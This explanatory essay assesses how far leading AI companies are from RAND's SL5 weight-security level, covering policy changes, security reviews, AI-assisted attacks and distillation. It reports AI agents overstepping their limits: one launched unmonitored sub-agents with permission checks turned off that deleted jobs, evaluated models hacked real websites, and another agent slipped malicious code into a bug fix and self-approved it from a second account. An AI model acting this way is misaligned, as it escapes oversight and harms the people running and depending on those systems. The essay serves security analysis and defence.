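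The government can still intervene if a company refuses its help, though. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. According to Just Security, Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and locked out its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. The export-control powers it had used do not require a partnership with the company. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the government's behind-the-scenes role to "a secret regulatory regime". If officials can intervene anyway, shared vetting might even protect companies, because it gives the government a reason to trust foreign researchers instead of excluding them.

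A company's own government may also be an attacker, or may misuse a model it has helped to protect. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. SL5 offers limited protection against a company's own government, which can use court orders and legislation to get what a foreign state would have to steal. An agency that vets the staff, certifies the encryptors and tests the defences also knows a great deal about how to defeat them, and this shared weakness could make eight supposedly independent layers fail together. Companies could reduce the danger by dividing these jobs among several bodies and keeping the cryptographic keys themselves, but that would not help against a legal order to hand over the keys.

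Leaving everything to the company is also risky. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls and might secretly train a model to serve their personal interests. Outside vetting and testing would make such training harder to hide. Which danger is greater depends on the country and the company. RAND's levels can't be used to decide this because they measure the strength of an attack, not who has a right to the weights.

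The last objection is that intelligence agencies have also lost many secrets. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with a Top Secret clearance, took a huge number of classified files from the NSA. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. China stole security-clearance files from the vetting system that AI companies would now rely on.

These losses do not prove that SL5 is impossible, because RAND's definition allows for some successful attacks. Judging whether an agency meets that definition would require knowing how many such operations failed, and that number is secret. However, the risk of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts. A system with an 80% chance of stopping each operation has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of stopping all of five independent operations.

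The Snowden case is more damaging than the definition of SL5 suggests, because he was one insider and RAND expects a system to stop insiders from SL3 upwards. The best reply is that weights are easier to guard than an agency's files. Thousands of analysts have to read intelligence reports, and a single page can be valuable. Government help is likely to be most useful for choosing and monitoring the few people with access to weights, while the company's own engineering has to limit copying.

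## 2025 to December 2026: how far AI companies are from SL5

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while others were much further behind. Companies did not publish their levels, so this was an informed guess. Some gaps were basic. For example, researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops.

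How close a company gets to SL5 depends partly on which attackers it tries to stop. Anthropic has explained in writing which attackers it tries to stop and why.

### Anthropic leaves out insiders

Anthropic has had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. In the early versions, a model that crossed a danger threshold triggered a stricter set of safeguards. One such set, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3.

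In May 2025, Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect and shortened the list of attackers that the standard had to stop. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all insiders under a state's control, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for themselves.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. ASL-3 was mainly a response to the risk that a model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic thought this risk came from many people using a model without its safeguards, and that they were more likely to do so through a jailbreak (prompting that bypasses the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. The other danger Anthropic considered was an AI system sabotaging the company's own research, which requires no theft.

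One weakness in the argument about jailbreaks is that a company can fix a jailbreak once it finds out about it, but if one employee publishes the weights, everyone has the model without safeguards and the company can't take it back. The small number of possible thieves makes a theft less likely but no less harmful. The exclusion also leaves ASL-3 short of RAND's SL3, which should stop insiders as well as criminal gangs.

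### From commitment to recommendation

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, as version 3.0. The old policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) explained that this might be impossible at the higher levels, and cited RAND's verdict on SL5 as an example. It had met ASL-3 alone at a reasonable cost, but did not expect to do the same for later levels. Its tests also could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and the US government had little interest in safety rules. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

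The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI systems that can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that the industry have "security roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic's own plan for such systems includes "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, but does not specify a security level. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, keeps this division.

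Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, it may only let the least careful company take the lead. This argument is somewhat persuasive for weight security. If several companies have similarly strong models, a state can steal from the one with the weakest security, so SL5 at one company would do little to stop the state from getting such a model. The argument is much weaker for a company with a clear lead, because a state couldn't steal an equally strong model from anyone else.

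Under its policy, if Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It makes a similar promise to match its competitors if all of them have strong safeguards. It makes no such promise for a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards, which is probably the most likely case, but says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case.

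Even the industry-wide recommendation stops short of SL5. Anthropic wants developers to show that theft of weights, even by groups backed by top-tier states, will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Yet SL4 covers only those states' standard operations, and a model that automates AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. SL4 might be enough under a credible international safety regime, since in Anthropic's view the member countries need not count as threats to each other's weights. Without such a regime, SL4 looks too low for Anthropic's goal.

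The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a broader criticism in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The original policy was meant to agree in advance what a company would do if a model reached a certain threshold. Mowshowitz now expects any leading company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks companies should honour their thresholds even then, because they will always find reasons to make an exception when they are in a hurry to release something. He accepts that rules should sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changing them. This matters for SL5 because a company would have to adopt it before having proof that it was needed.

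### What Anthropic admitted in August

Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an appendix on weight security describes ASL-3 as protection against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. ASL-3 doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or states that chain together new zero-days. Anthropic added that no leading developer, itself included, could stop them. Anthropic is well placed to judge its own security and has no commercial reason to exaggerate its weakness, but it can't know as much about its competitors.

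The appendix lists ten controls. Some, such as a limit on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access to weights, and a block on any software not on an approved list, resemble parts of the SL5 draft standard. Others, such as hardware security keys and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts, are good corporate practice. None is an air gap, a shielded room or a chip that decrypts weights only inside itself. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the controls from the public version without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell which have known weaknesses.

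Anthropic expects securing model weights to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies. AI models improve faster than defences do. And as companies make it harder to misuse or copy a model through its public interface, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

Some incidents in the same report involved attackers much less capable than a state, or no attacker at all. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had held back from general release. They had access to it for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had accessed the weights.

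In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, outside Anthropic's monitoring. Staff found out because one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses such clusters. An SL5 network would have to stop even an agent that was trying to avoid detection.

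Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was still relying on ASL-3 although it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Anthropic's released ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing Model 2 as one of many exploratory models it does not intend to release. Anthropic therefore already has the kind of internal model that the SL5 draft standard is meant to protect, years before the Task Force expects that protection to be available.

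An outside review of the report would not establish how strong the defences are. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must commission one only if a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Its oversight trust can also request a review, but did not in August. Reviewers must have experience testing AI models for dangerous abilities. They assess the report's evidence and reasoning, but the review does not require anyone to try to steal the weights.

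### First experiments with isolation

Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had launched its moonshot security projects. On 19 October, it reported that it had built a prototype of its key workflows and infrastructure under "extreme security practices", and judged that it had broadly achieved its first goal. The prototype is an early attempt to find out whether an AI company could still work under something like SL5. A prototype can show where work slows down, but Anthropic has not moved its real research into one, and it assesses its own progress.

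OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. It made the change after a research model gained limited access to the internet, so the aim is to contain models rather than to stop spies. The change also makes theft harder, because a training job that can't reach the internet can't easily send weights there. But an air gap has to cut off every connected system, including the machines that staff use to start jobs and read results. A spy could also bribe an employee or tamper with a chip without using the training job's connection.

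Companies can also be wrong about whether they have isolated a system. Mowshowitz points out that models in Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI. An SL5 network's isolation would therefore need to be tested regularly by people who assume it has failed.

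### The December reviews

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied their security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

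Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

Anthropic's objection makes the rating less certain but doesn't show that it is too low. Outside reviewers may miss strong defences, but they may also miss an unmonitored cluster or a key held by a contractor. Anthropic's own documents also support the conclusion. They leave sophisticated insiders out of scope, so the company would struggle to claim all of SL3, and they leave out states with new zero-days, so it can't claim SL4. Less is public about OpenAI's defences, so its rating depends more on the unnamed sources.

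If both estimates are roughly right, the leading companies moved up by less than one level in the 19 months after Thiergart's talk. To meet the Task Force's target, they would need to move up about two more levels by 2028 or 2029.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about risk. She thought they could do much more and that the government should require them to. The companies have started to recruit people who know how states operate. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI had hired from the CIA. Former officers can recognise an approach by a foreign intelligence service and design better vetting, but they lose access to current secret intelligence when they leave.

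### How AI helps attackers

RAND defined its attackers by their people, time and money, and AI lets an attacker do more with each. In May 2025, Thiergart treated it as a milestone that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find one zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) described misuse on a larger scale. CyberScoop reported that one workflow had produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month. Attackers linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

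If AI agents let each of the ten people in an OC3 operation do the work of ten, the operation would have the labour of 100 people, as many as RAND assumed for OC4. It would still lack a state's intercepted communications, trained spies and influence over suppliers. But a company that had just reached SL3 and then changed nothing might no longer stop criminals. The levels are defined by which attackers a company can stop, so it has to keep improving its security to stay at the same level.

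AI attacks also weaken some measures that SL5 relies on. The UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs the models acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It hid the code in a genuine bug fix, then approved the change from a second account. A rule that two people must approve each operation on the weights would fail in the same way if the system checked for two accounts instead of two people. The case also supports RAND's strict rules on outside software.

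Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. His statement makes it harder to assume that top-priority operations to steal such models are years away, though it does not mean that his ministry is already trying. In December, AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to enter several agencies' systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. If the officials are right, government security practices, on which much of SL5 is based, also need to improve.

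The most direct threat to the SL5 draft standard may be that its encryption could be broken. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December that unpublished discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Eight technology companies urged everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report, adds that US authorities saw no immediate or widespread danger.

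The draft relies on cryptography to protect the links between sites, the couriers' drives and the data entering the chips, and to sign approved code. If both encryptors on a link use the same weak method, one discovery defeats both. An attacker who records the traffic today may also be able to decrypt it later. Because the discoveries are secret, outsiders can't tell which of these protections are vulnerable.

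### How AI helps defenders

Defenders can use the same models to search their own systems. Anthropic said in January 2026 that its security researchers had worked with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on using AI to find flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers do. In September, someone used Claude to break into ChatGPT as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). A spy could use the same skill to carry out a real breach.

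The optimistic argument is that a piece of software has only a finite number of flaws. If it stops changing and nobody adds new ones, every flaw that the defender fixes is gone for good. The defender also has the source code and may have a stronger model than the attacker. How far this goes depends on how many flaws are left. Suppose that a system starts with 1,000 serious flaws, that the attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one that remains, and that one is enough to get in. The attacker's chance of success is then

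- if the defender removes 90%, leaving 100 flaws: 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%
- if the defender removes 99%, leaving 10 flaws: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%
- if the defender removes 99.9%, leaving one flaw: 5%

So most of the drop in the attacker's chance of success comes from removing the last few flaws, and removing the first nine in ten barely lowers it. If the next update adds ten new flaws to the one that was left, the chance goes back up to 43%. An AI company that changes its software every day may never remove every flaw.

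Thiergart argued in 2025 that SL5 would require radically simpler systems, and AI strengthens that case because a model might be able to check a small, fixed program around the weights almost completely. AI could also make it cheaper to write software in-house and to prove that hardware components match their specifications, two of the most laborious items in RAND's SL5 benchmark. It helps much less against a bribed custodian, a tampered chip or a signal leaking through a wall, and it can't replace a flawed chip already in use. I expect AI to help the defender of an SL5 network more than the defender of an ordinary AI company, whose systems are larger and change constantly.

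### Copying a model through the front door

Securing a model's weights does not stop distillation, which needs only the model's answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the US agencies' September warning concerned Chinese AI companies. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of distilling its models since February.

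Distillation takes very little data compared with theft. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and they make another model measurably better at certain high-risk tasks. If each transcript has 20,000 tokens at four bytes each, the total is

- 10,000 × 20,000 × 4 bytes = 800 megabytes

That is 0.04% of a 2-terabyte model, and less than 2% of RAND's monthly output limit for SL5. The copy will usually be worse than the original, but any output limit low enough to prevent the copying would also rule out a normal commercial service.

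The defences therefore have to work on the content of the answers. Anthropic hides most of a model's reasoning behind summaries, and has a smaller model shorten some of the text that its Fable 5 model writes between actions. To test these defences, it trained other models on the resulting transcripts. They learned clearly less about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. As the defences improve, states have more reason to try to steal the weights instead.
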